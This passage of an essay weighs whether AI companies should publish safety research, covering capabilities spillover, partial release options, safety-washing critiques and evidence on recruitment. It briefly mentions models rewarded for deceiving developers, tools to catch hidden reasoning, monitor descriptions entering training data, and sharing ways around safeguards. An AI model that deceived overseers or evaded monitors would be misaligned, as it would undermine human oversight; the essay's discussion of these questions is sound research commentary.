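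Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that ideas which greatly improve capabilities are harder to come up with than Leake assumes. He added that ideas alone are of little use, because capabilities researchers already have far more than they can try and lack evidence about which ones work. Chan agreed, pointing out that many clever ideas in deep learning have failed, and that the inventors of many successful techniques probably misunderstood why they worked. In his view, an alignment researcher who finds a way to make training cheaper, and then runs the experiments to prove it, should have noticed by then that this is capabilities research.

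H3 partly supports this reply, because Fu and colleagues had to do the experiments themselves, and most people who read about induction heads didn't build a new architecture. But it also partly counts against the reply, because Olsson's paper gave Fu's team evidence that one particular ability mattered, which is more than a loose idea.

In another reply, a commenter estimated that more than ten times as many people work directly on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally good, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities research by less than 10%, and the side effects of their safety papers should be smaller than that. The commenter concluded that ending publication would do far more harm than good if it slowed safety research by half. The weak point is the assumption that a safety researcher's side effects can't exceed an ordinary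 capabilities researcher's whole output. Someone offered RLHF, which has been commercially successful, as a counterexample. The commenter doubted that it was a good one, and the two did not settle the question.

Another reply, made in the discussion of H3, is that if capabilities are "easier" because there are already many ways to make a model more capable, one more adds little. Alignment may have no workable method at all, and in that case a single good one would be worth far more, even if everybody could read about it. This seems the best answer to Leake's general argument, but it doesn't justify publishing a particular paper that helps capabilities a lot and alignment only slightly.

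Leake's position also softened in the discussion. Leake explained that the post was meant to make people weigh whether to publish, because many did so by default. Leake also named some theoretical subjects that were probably good to publish, such as what goals an AI should have.

Hobbhahn and Chan see no general answer and recommend matching the audience to the risk. Researchers can show a draft privately to a few trusted people, post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, put it on arXiv, or submit it to a conference, and each step reaches more readers who don't care about alignment. Most papers can safely be submitted to a conference. A basic insight into how neural networks work should start with the private group, because nobody can take it back. Hobbhahn and Chan tell newcomers not to worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do serious harm.

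Hobbhahn and Chan note that a private group usually leaves out people who are new to the field, which is a drawback for a company that wants to recruit. They also think most of a paper's direct benefit to alignment comes through a fairly small community of researchers working on similar topics. A private draft could therefore preserve much of the scientific value while losing nearly all the recruits.

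One commenter on their post was willing to accept that loss. The commenter liked Anthropic's transformer circuits work but thought it "pretty harmful to publish", and preferred to recruit through research workshops where the organizers choose the guests. The other person in the exchange argued that excellent public work attracts many researchers who then do useful interpretability work of their own. A workshop can recruit people with less risk, but only people the organizers have already heard of. It probably wouldn't reach a neuroscientist who has never thought about AI but might come across a striking paper.

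Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, had a larger version of the same idea. Ideally, he wanted a big interpretability community whose members shared everything with each other, kept it from everyone else, and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. Frontier developers would have trouble making that promise, so the community would exclude many interpretability researchers.

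Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly opposed secrecy and wanted people to choose their projects more carefully. He argued that research that would do direct harm if published is mostly not worth doing, and that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyze the field. Casper came to a similar view. This advice suits an academic, who can pick another topic, but a company needs to know its own models' weaknesses whether or not it can publish them, so it will always have some safety research it should keep private.

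### Publishing part of a result

Companies have several ways to publish less than everything, and each protects against different costs.

Redaction works best when the sensitive part of a paper is a detail. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. They found millions of "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, and deception. They left out the model's size, removed the units from some plots, and used a simplified tokenizer, the component that divides text into pieces. They explained that the model was proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons".

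These omissions make the paper less useful to anyone who wants to repeat the work. Templeton and colleagues studied how their results improved with more computing power, but without the model's size, readers can't easily work out how many features they would need for their own model, or how much computing power the search would take. Readers do learn a good deal about the method's failures. For example, about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Templeton and colleagues seem to have lost very little by leaving these details out, since few people who admired the paper probably cared about the missing units.

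A delay is better suited to secrets that lose their value over time. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on "strategic" papers is the usual example. By the time such a paper comes out, competitors may have found the result themselves, or the company may have moved on to a better method. A short delay also makes sense when a paper describes a flaw the company is about to fix, or an alarming early result that needs checking. A delay does little about the risk of papers ending up in training data, because a description of a monitor can influence future models whenever it is published, unless the company has replaced the monitor by then.

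But six months is a long time for readers to wait. If a result is meant to help within 6 to 18 months, the range Lindsey gives, the embargo could last until the short end of that range before any other company benefits. Meanwhile, another group may publish the same finding first, and an author who applies for a job during the embargo can't show the work to a prospective employer.

A company can also repeat a result on an open model, as Anthropic did when it demonstrated its improved Jacobian lens on a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen. It also released ready-made lenses, which have the same mathematical form as the old lens, so researchers can substitute them in their existing experiments. They can check the method thoroughly without learning anything about how Anthropic builds Claude.

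Outside researchers can't check whether a method demonstrated on an open model works equally well on Claude. This matters most for the newest models, which may behave in ways that smaller ones don't. Lindsey reports, for instance, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A tool meant to catch hidden reasoning could do well on an open model that does little of it and still fail on the models where developers need it. Researchers who want to show that a method works on both an open model and Claude have to do the experiments twice. Publishing an open-model version also does nothing to slow capabilities research, because it reveals the whole method in a form that is easy to use. Fu and colleagues could have used the finding about induction heads just as well if Anthropic had demonstrated it only on somebody else's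 model.

The fourth option is to share a result only with other companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, exists partly to do this. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a Forum agreement to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". This option suits a newly discovered way around safeguards, which other developers need to know about but which should be kept from attackers.

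The agreement seems to cover warnings better than remedies. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the agreement's list of worrying capabilities includes models' ability to act autonomously, but the public description does not appear to commit companies to sharing the alignment or control techniques that would deal with it. It is also unclear how binding the commitments are. Academics and independent researchers get nothing from the arrangement and may spend months repeating work that several companies have already done. A result shared only through the Forum is also almost useless for recruitment, because its authors get no public credit.

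### A worked choice

Suppose a company has finished an interpretability paper and is deciding what to do with it. All the numbers here are invented points on a single scale. They cover only the company's recruiting gains and what the company and the public lose when sensitive information gets out.

| Choice | Gain in recruiting | Loss from leaks | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 16 | −6 |
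| Redacted version | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Six-month delay | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| No publication | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company should publish the redacted version, because it is the only option better than publishing nothing. A manager who considered only full release and no publication would have withheld the paper and lost 4 points.

Some of these estimates could be fairly far off without changing which option is best. Full release would become the best choice only if its loss from leaks were below 6 instead of 16, and the delayed paper only if its loss were below 1. The choice is more sensitive to the estimates for the redacted paper. If its loss were above 8 instead of 4, or its recruiting gain below 4 instead of 8, the company would do better to publish nothing. The same would be true if all three versions attracted less than half as many good researchers as the company believed.

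The most doubtful estimate is probably the redacted paper's loss from leaks, because it is based on the assumption that cutting some details removes three-quarters of the danger. That is reasonable when the danger lies in the size of the model or the design of a safeguard. It would have been badly wrong for induction heads, where Fu and colleagues used the central idea and needed none of the details Anthropic might have cut. If redaction removed none of the danger, the redacted version would lose 16, for a total of −8, and publishing nothing, at 0, would narrowly beat delaying publication, at −1.

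That margin is small, and the table gives no credit for the good a paper does when other developers use it to make their models safer. If this benefit were worth more than 1 point, and a delay didn't reduce it, the company should publish after six months. Leake would say that for most papers this benefit is smaller than the help they give to capabilities, while Leake's critics would say it is the largest number in the calculation.

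## The critics' case: the pitch draws idealists into companies that speed up AI

Some critics would count as a loss many of the good recruits whom the company in that example counted as gains. They agree with Amodei that safety research attracts staff, but object that it attracts them to companies racing to build more powerful AI.

The argument has four premises:

1. Visible safety work makes an AI company look responsible.
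2. Looking responsible attracts capable people who would otherwise stay away.
3. Many of these people, or their results, end up making AI more capable.
4. The gain in safety does not make up for this.

Remmelt Ellen defended all four in a post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). Ellen wrote that looking serious about safety "helps labs to recruit idealistic capability researchers", as well as to lobby politicians and win customers. Those researchers speed up AI from their first day, so the pitch can do harm even if they never change teams. An engineer might, for example, take a job making models faster and feel better about it because the company has a famous interpretability team.

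In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a much longer account of how alignment research advanced capabilities. But he says he can't reliably work out whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He concludes that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power. A reader could accept Ngo's account and still think that some safety researchers should join these companies.

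Critics accuse companies of looking safer than they are, of taking researchers away from independent groups and universities, and of steering safety staff toward work that improves products. These charges need different evidence, and a company could be guilty of any one of them without the others, but critics often conflate them.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing is the charge that a company uses safety work, which may itself be good, to look more responsible than it is. Ellen's example is interpretability and its "pretty visualisations" of a model's internals. A commenter in *A rocket interpretability analogy* compared the field's focus on interpretability to searching under the light, because the work is "legible" and lets people show they have done real work on alignment. This would also make it good advertising. But legible work is easier for outsiders to check, so a company that wanted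 only to look safe would take a risk by publishing it.

Some safety work protects a company's reputation more directly. Ngo calls it "product safety" or, less charitably, "brand safety". He traces OpenAI's early efforts to the discovery that users were getting GPT-2 to write pornography, some of it involving children. Preventing that is worthwhile whatever the motive, and Ngo recalls that most alignment researchers at OpenAI saw it as a step toward guardrails against much larger dangers. Still, an applicant mainly worried about human extinction should probably not give a company full credit for everything it calls safety work.

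OpenAI's Superalignment team is a better example for the critics. The company announced the team in 2023 and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after reportedly refusing many of the team's requests for computing power. Anyone who joined because of the promise had good reason to feel misled, even if the promise was sincere.

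Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks such promises rarely bind a company. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, he pointed out that Anthropic had used strong commitment language in its first responsible scaling policy and later weakened it. (The third version, which came out after he spoke, mostly dropped the word "commitment".) Shah approved of the changes, because the best safety measures change as research does, but he thought Google had been more honest in avoiding the word from the start. A published paper is somewhat better evidence than a promise, but it is still weak evidence of what the company will fund next year.

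Shah would rather rely on outside checks, such as auditors with real access to a company and detailed scorecards. One such scorecard is AI Lab Watch, in which one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, rates companies' safety practices. If the companies accepted a scorecard like this as fair, they might compete for the top rating, and applicants could compare a company's publicity with its behavior. Shah was unsure whether audits were politically feasible, or whether AI Lab Watch had achieved much yet.

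Defenders of safety teams also argue that a company that only wanted good press could get more of it by spending its money on curing diseases than on alignment research. This seems right about the general public, most of whom have never read an alignment paper. It is less convincing about recruitment, because the researchers a company wants to hire do read those papers.

### Researchers who might have worked elsewhere

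Independent groups can rarely match what the companies offer. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one alignment researcher estimated that a capabilities job would very likely pay ten times as much as the researcher's current one. Another commenter, from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described a disadvantage in publishing. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to record their reasoning, and how to make them better agents. Its members saw these ideas as easy ways to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to theory.

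Nobody gave the group credit for its restraint. It had trouble keeping staff and raising money over the next few years, though its funding has improved since the start of 2026 and it is now growing reasonably fast. The commenter thought the group might have become bigger and better known if it had pursued those ideas. A cautious group therefore has to compete for researchers against companies that have published many papers, while outsiders can't see its most responsible decisions. The commenter didn't say where the departing staff went, so the story is better evidence that the group had difficulties than that companies caused them.

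The usual reply is that some safety research needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power. Amodei's team at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 specialized chips at a time when doctoral students at leading universities were glad to have ten. Nobody outside Anthropic can study the internals of its newest model without its permission. This reply does not apply to work that outsiders could do just as well, and Farquhar and Shah say their own team has many ideas for such work. The critics' complaint is therefore stronger when a researcher leaves a university to study small open models at a company than when one leaves to study Claude.

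People also leave these companies. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known alignment researchers to have worked at OpenAI, later moved from industry to government. Daniel Kokotajlo became widely known for his warnings about AI after he resigned from OpenAI. The Prague commenter argued that if Kokotajlo had been more cautious and never joined, he would have struggled to get anyone's attention, and that Ngo also owes part of his audience to his former employers. Ngo accepted much of this but said that he and Kokotajlo had not planned it, and that most alignment staff at OpenAI became worse at resisting the pressures there.

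Ngo says that being close to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, which fits poorly with the premise that safety work is what attracts recruits. If many recruits are like him, a company that stopped publishing safety research would lose few of them. He also recalls that DeepMind's technical AGI safety team had trouble recruiting around 2018 because it took AGI so seriously, and that it mainly hired people without a traditional machine learning background.

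### Safety research that improves products

The charge that safety work helps advance AI capabilities is the most serious of the three, because it could be true even if everyone involved is sincere. Ngo's history begins at OpenAI, where Amodei wanted a language model strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Early models were too weak to follow instructions, and Irving later recalled that the team struggled for a while before deciding to make the models stronger. According to Ngo, the needs of safety research were a significant part of Amodei's case for building GPT-2 and GPT-3, though Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy internally.

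The defense that safety researchers need frontier models also supports the critics' case. Giving a safety team access to a model the company already has does little harm, but if the company builds a stronger model for the team to study, it speeds up AI whatever the team discovers.

The next step was RLHF, which trains models on human judgments. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its labelers preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, another researcher, cautioned that this probably exaggerates the improvement, because the smaller model was trained specifically to produce answers those labelers liked. Even a much smaller improvement would have been commercially valuable.

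WebGPT is a clearer example of a safety argument recruiting people to a product. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was working on a model that could browse the internet. He described it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. That argument attracted several researchers who cared mainly about alignment. The project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a former member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman's reasoning was plausible, since readers can check an answer that comes with sources. But the version of ChatGPT that started the boom lacked browsing, the feature that was supposed to make WebGPT honest.

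Ngo finds the same pattern at the other two companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, persuaded colleagues that they were falling behind on language models, and helped start the company's first large one. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said of this work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic presented its first paper as a direct attempt at alignment that aimed to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed, so the company had to build one, which became Claude's predecessor.

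Christiano has defended the work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have created an "overhang" of unused potential. People would have underestimated language models for longer and spent less on them, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once somebody noticed what the models could do. On this view, developing RLHF early made the future safer by using up some of the easy gains.

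Ngo replies that doing something earlier usually lets people do more later. The overhang argument works only if some other input, such as chips or money, limits the pace. He complains that safety-minded people also kept finding reasons to speed up each of those inputs. Sam Altman used to tell him that faster progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of computing power.

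This is good evidence that the overhang argument is easy to abuse. It doesn't prove that Christiano was wrong about RLHF, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Ngo's history has a similar weakness. He can show that alignment researchers built important parts of these products, but how much harm that did depends on how soon somebody else would have built them.

Ngo expects the pattern to continue with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check. A method for grading such tasks could also be used to train models on them, so it might make current models more capable long before anyone knows whether it works on much stronger ones. He also worries about Anthropic's efforts to automate alignment research, since a model that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too.

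The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied in the comments that restricting which questions researchers may ask was the opposite of good science, but also named points on which a more detailed analysis from Ngo could prompt a substantial career change. This is unusually open for someone whose job is being criticized, and it suggests that the two sides disagree partly about facts.

In most of Ngo's examples, researchers found their own reasons to work on capabilities, so managers did not have to order them to. Money, prestige and a reluctance to think badly of powerful colleagues all helped. Evidence of direct pressure is weaker. Ellen repeated a rumor that Google managers had made safety researchers spend some of their hours on Gemini, but admitted being unable to confirm it. In the 2024 discussion *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, one commenter had heard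 that OpenAI staff were under a lot of pressure to make their safety work useful for products, but would have been surprised if the company had pushed them to work directly on larger models. Another participant thought that people hired for research on catastrophic risks had basically not been moved against their will.

### Reasons to join anyway

80,000 Hours has defended joining these companies, and its job board sends applicants to them. In a reply to Ellen, it said that working at one can be the best career step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. In its published advice, it also says that a careful AI project could be a huge force for good, that a leading company is a good place to learn, and that nobody has been very good at predicting which research will help safety. Ellen objected that people browsing the job board would apply without reading the warnings in that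 advice.

80,000 Hours later lost some of its confidence in OpenAI and limited its listings there to jobs directly concerned with safety or security. It argued that these jobs could still be valuable at a reckless company. For example, even a company that cares nothing about human extinction wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and the world is probably safer if it succeeds.

A commenter under Ellen's post went further and defended taking capabilities jobs. The commenter argued that if a safety-minded applicant refuses one, somebody less concerned will do the work almost as well, and the company will have one fewer employee who worries about the risks. The problem with this argument is that it depends on the applicant being easy to replace when estimating the harm they would do but hard to replace when estimating the good. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a critic called similar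 reasoning "a kind of accounting fraud". The argument is more persuasive for an average engineer who would push unusually hard for caution than for a brilliant one who would mostly keep quiet.

Some employees do criticize their companies publicly. In *leogao’s shortform*, Leo Gao criticized OpenAI for expressing solidarity with Anthropic in its dispute with the US Department of War and then signing its own contract with the department. Ngo names Gao as one of the few people at OpenAI who now do this well. Ngo found no public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there, and discovered that he had once downvoted a post criticizing the alignment community's ties to AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

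People who care about safety can also change what a company releases, at least if they run the company. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. He also praises the early public interpretability work of Chris Olah's team, which outsiders have used ever since. Ellen would reply that published safety research can also inspire new capabilities, as the work on induction heads did.

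The deepest disagreement is over how much good ordinary safety work does. Ellen thinks that safety researchers at these companies can't catch up with the engineers who are making the systems larger and more complicated. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the methods companies are already using and developing will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. He thinks the arguments for catastrophe justify a lot of work but don't show that it is likely. For instance, developers may accidentally reward a model for deceiving them, but he expects them to train it on tasks that last a week or a month at most. He thinks such a model would learn to cheat on tasks of that length, which is very different from learning to pursue a plan to take over the world. He also expects many problems to appear early enough for researchers to study them. He doesn't base his view on the good behavior of current models, which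 he considers weak evidence about much more capable ones.

If Shah is right, another competent researcher at Google DeepMind is doing useful work on a solvable problem, so speeding up AI somewhat may be tolerable. In Ellen's view, the same researcher does little except make a dangerous company more attractive. Irving, whose position is somewhere in between, wrote that safety work at companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He said the arguments for doing it are correct in many cases, but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

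### What could be counted

Ngo argues from the careers of a few influential people, while Ellen gives general reasons. Someone with access to company records could test part of their case by checking where everyone hired onto a safety team in one year was working three years later. If a third had moved to capabilities teams, the critics would have a strong point, but if nearly all were still doing safety research or had left for independent groups, the fear that companies turn safety staff into capabilities researchers would look exaggerated.

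But job titles would not reveal the problem that worries Ngo most, since the researchers who joined WebGPT would have counted as alignment staff throughout. A better study would also have outside experts judge the work without knowing which team produced it, then trace which results ended up in products. It could start with the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, because so many of them were about improving human feedback. Even with a perfect count, Shah and Ellen would still disagree about whether the safety gained was worth the speed, because that depends on how hard it will be to align systems that nobody has built yet.

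## Whether publication in fact attracts safety researchers

Amodei and Ellen disagree about whether recruiting through safety research does good, but both assume it works. The evidence is thin. One researcher has explained in detail how publication rules led him to change jobs, a fellowship program has released some figures, and two firms have counted job moves among people who mostly don't work on safety.

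### Carlini's move to Anthropic

Nicholas Carlini studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail or reveal secrets. He joined Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI labs, in 2018 after finishing his PhD, and considered it a dream job. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind. In March 2025, Carlini announced that he was leaving for Anthropic and published a shortened version of the explanation he had sent to colleagues.

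He explained that he made the decision because he thinks research on security and on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default, as the field has a lot to learn in little time. His other reason was that he thinks scientists should write papers for other scientists, without promotional polish or legal hedging. A company could approve every paper and still violate this second principle if its reviewers asked for softer wording, as Google's reportedly did with the paper that mentioned Google Translate.

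According to Carlini, DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, and getting a paper approved had become considerably harder over several years. He had no complaint about his colleagues or direct managers. He had kept publishing, but said he managed it only because he was willing to "force my way through" whatever the rules were. A less stubborn researcher would presumably have published less. Carlini gave his Google colleagues more detail than he made public, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers were protecting trade secrets, avoiding embarrassment or just being slow.

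Before he accepted the new job, he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his view. As he understood it, Anthropic publishes what it learns about safety because it regards safety as research, since everyone needs these systems to be safe and nobody yet knows how to make them so. It doesn't publish its work on training the best models or designing products, which it doesn't consider research. He added that he did not trust Anthropic completely, and that nobody should trust any company that much.

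In a side note, Carlini admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. This limits what other applicants can infer from his case, because he was already one of the best-known researchers in his field and Anthropic may not offer a new graduate the terms that persuaded him.

Freedom to publish explains why Carlini left DeepMind better than it explains why he chose Anthropic. He spent several months deciding between joining Anthropic, founding a security nonprofit, and applying for a university post, though he considered the university only briefly. He had several potential funders for the nonprofit and had worked out much of the logistics. Either alternative would probably have let him publish more freely than an AI company would. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before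 their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he liked that he could leave after two months if the job went badly, while a nonprofit or a university would have required a commitment of two or three years.

Carlini therefore seems to have treated freedom to publish as a minimum requirement. DeepMind no longer met it, and among the options that did, he chose the one where he expected to have the most influence. If other researchers think this way, loosening a restrictive publication policy helps a company recruit them a lot until they find the policy acceptable, but further loosening helps little.

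Carlini committed to only one year at Anthropic and planned to reconsider after that. He was still there in April 2026, when he was interviewed about using AI to find security flaws (Wilson and Gray, 2026, *Feature Interview*). He had recently given a conference talk showing that Claude Opus 4.6 could find and exploit flaws in popular open-source software. The talk fits the policy he had described, but a talk about how capable a company's model is may also be good publicity for the company. A paper that embarrassed Anthropic would be a harder test of the policy. Carlini does not seem to have explained publicly why he stayed.

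### Leike, Sutskever and employers that publish little

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is better known but weaker evidence about publication. Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, noticed that his new job sounded almost identical to the old one. She inferred that a company's demonstrated commitment to safety might become increasingly important in hiring. Her inference is reasonable, but it is a columnist's reading of a few resignations.

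Leike did not mention freedom to publish in his announcement, and he had little obvious reason to complain about it. OpenAI had let his team publish papers, and he had co-written its 2022 promise to share its alignment research. The computing power that the team reportedly never received is a more likely grievance.

Anthropic's papers may still have helped to attract Lazzaro. He cited an interpretability paper the company had released the week before as one of the signs that it took safety seriously.

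The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned from OpenAI in the same month and soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which published almost no research in its first year. It had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024. The two former leaders both found colleagues, though they took opposite approaches to openness.

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, and in the same announcement invited engineers to apply. It hired people afterwards but remained small, and two years later its leaders said the research had largely failed.

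Both organizations could rely on reputations from earlier public work. Sutskever helped create the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and the institute had published its arguments online for well over a decade. Candidates had plenty to read before committing to secret work. An unknown employer would probably find it much harder to recruit for such work. A famous one could stop publishing and see no effect on recruitment for several years, because candidates would still be reading its old papers.

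### Fellows who publish, and how many stay

According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the Anthropic Fellows Program began in December 2024 with places for 10 to 15 outside researchers, and more than 80% of the first group produced research papers. Anthropic had hoped that every fellow would finish the program as first or joint first author of a paper.

By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in Anthropic's fellowship program. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the program, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The publication rate is lower than before, but this doesn't necessarily mean the program has got worse. Some recent fellows have probably not had time to finish their papers, and a fellowship now lasts four months instead of six.

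A hiring rate of 35% is impressive. If 150 of the 200 had completed the program, for example, more than 50 would have joined Anthropic, which is a lot for a small field. But fellows get much more than a chance to publish. They receive a stipend, about $15,000 of computing power a month and close attention from researchers they may have long admired, and they find out whether they like the company.

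Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a PhD, earlier publications or experience in machine learning, so a finished paper may be the best evidence it has of what a fellow can do. The paper therefore helps Anthropic decide whom to hire, whether or not it also attracted the fellow to the company. Anthropic could report whether fellows who published joined more often than those who didn't, but a higher rate would not show that publishing attracted them, because better researchers would be more likely both to publish and to get an offer.

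OpenAI started a similar pilot in September 2026. It offers fellows a stipend, computing power and mentoring, but no access to its internal systems, and expects each of them to produce a substantial paper, benchmark or dataset by February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). It is too early to know how many fellows will join the company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation, though it must have planned the fellowship earlier.

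Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is its safety team's outside advising. It also takes on doctoral students. LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026) describes one who began a six-month placement in June with the team that studies how people can oversee very capable models. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that most of that team's recent effort went into experiments it had not yet published. A student who needed a paper quickly would therefore have been taking some risk.

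None of these programs allows a fair comparison between employers. MATS, an independent ten-week fellowship, might allow one because it has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its records could show which company the fellows preferred when they had a choice, but its call for applications for autumn 2026 doesn't include those figures.

### Counting moves between companies

Figures on job changes cover far more people, but they come from firms with an interest in the subject. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, uses its own database of workers to help the companies it invests in hire staff. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire (2026) did not update these ratios in the next edition of its report.

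SignalFire also looked at how many of the people hired in the previous two years had stayed. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. DeepMind's figure is some evidence against the view that its publication rules were driving people away in large numbers. But the measure covers only recent hires, who would have known more about the rules when they accepted their jobs. It excludes people like Carlini, who had joined a more open lab years earlier and had the most reason to feel let down.

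Zeki Data, a British data company, gave newer figures exclusively to Fortune, which brought the company some publicity. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about 2 for every one who left by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that DeepMind's decline coincided with tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

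Much of the gap between the companies could come from growth. Nolan reports that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind. Suppose each company started a year with 100 people and lost 10. Anthropic would have to hire 162 people to finish with 252, a ratio of about 16 hires to each departure. DeepMind would have to hire 37 to finish with 127, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. Anthropic would appear about four times as successful, even though staff at the two companies were equally likely to leave.

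The timing does little to isolate the effect of DeepMind's publication rules either, because between 2023 and 2026 the company also absorbed Brain, reorganized itself around Gemini and faced new, well-funded competitors.

Where people went is more informative. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Moving to Anthropic may give a safety researcher freedom to publish, but it probably gives none to an engineer who goes there to train Claude. Zeki does not separate the two groups, and its data probably includes far more of these engineers than safety researchers.

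### Pay, computing power and conscience

DeepMind lost several of its most famous people in the summer of 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. In August, chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three prominent colleagues to found a company called Discovery Loop, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind.

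*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports current and former employees' explanations for the wider run of departures. Rivals were offering a lot of money, staff were frustrated at falling behind, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Some colleagues hoped to become very rich by getting shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before either company went public. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was discussing a valuation close to $1 trillion.

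Money is therefore a good explanation for leaving Google. It is a weaker explanation for why engineers preferred Anthropic to OpenAI in SignalFire's figures, since neither company had gone public, though the engineers may have expected Anthropic's shares to rise faster. Money may also matter less to people who already have plenty. Fortune (2026) called it the simplest explanation for Shazeer's and Jumper's departures, but noted that both were already extremely well paid and neither had given a public reason.

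Google's computing power should help it compete for researchers. According to Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*, Hassabis based his confidence partly on the company's data and hardware. People still left, perhaps because researchers treat computing power much as Carlini treated publication, leaving if they have too little but not staying just because they have a lot.

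Some researchers mainly want to work on the strongest models, even if the work is secret. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later became well known for explaining AI to the public, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, and Anthropic normally keeps this kind of work private. Karpathy said he was eager to get back to research and expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative".

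People also follow colleagues. Two researchers who had worked with Jumper on protein structures joined Anthropic shortly after he did, and Dean's group left together. One person's choice may have caused several moves that a count would treat as separate decisions.

In the DeepMind safety team's July 2026 hiring post, Farquhar and Shah listed the impact of the work first among the reasons to join, ahead of computing power and colleagues. They did not list freedom to publish. They have read many applications and presumably know what appeals to candidates, but they also had a reason not to mention publishing, because DeepMind's publication rules had become stricter.

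The DeepMind safety researcher who gave the fullest account of leaving in 2026 left over military contracts. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes months of trying to stop Google from selling AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on its use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner organized a petition to Dean that about 250 colleagues signed, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Google signed a deal in April anyway, and Turner found he could no longer do any work.

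Turner resigned without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so he did not leave for higher pay or a better offer. He does not give publication rules as a reason. He was writing about ethics, so he may still have been unhappy with those rules, but he thought he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed.

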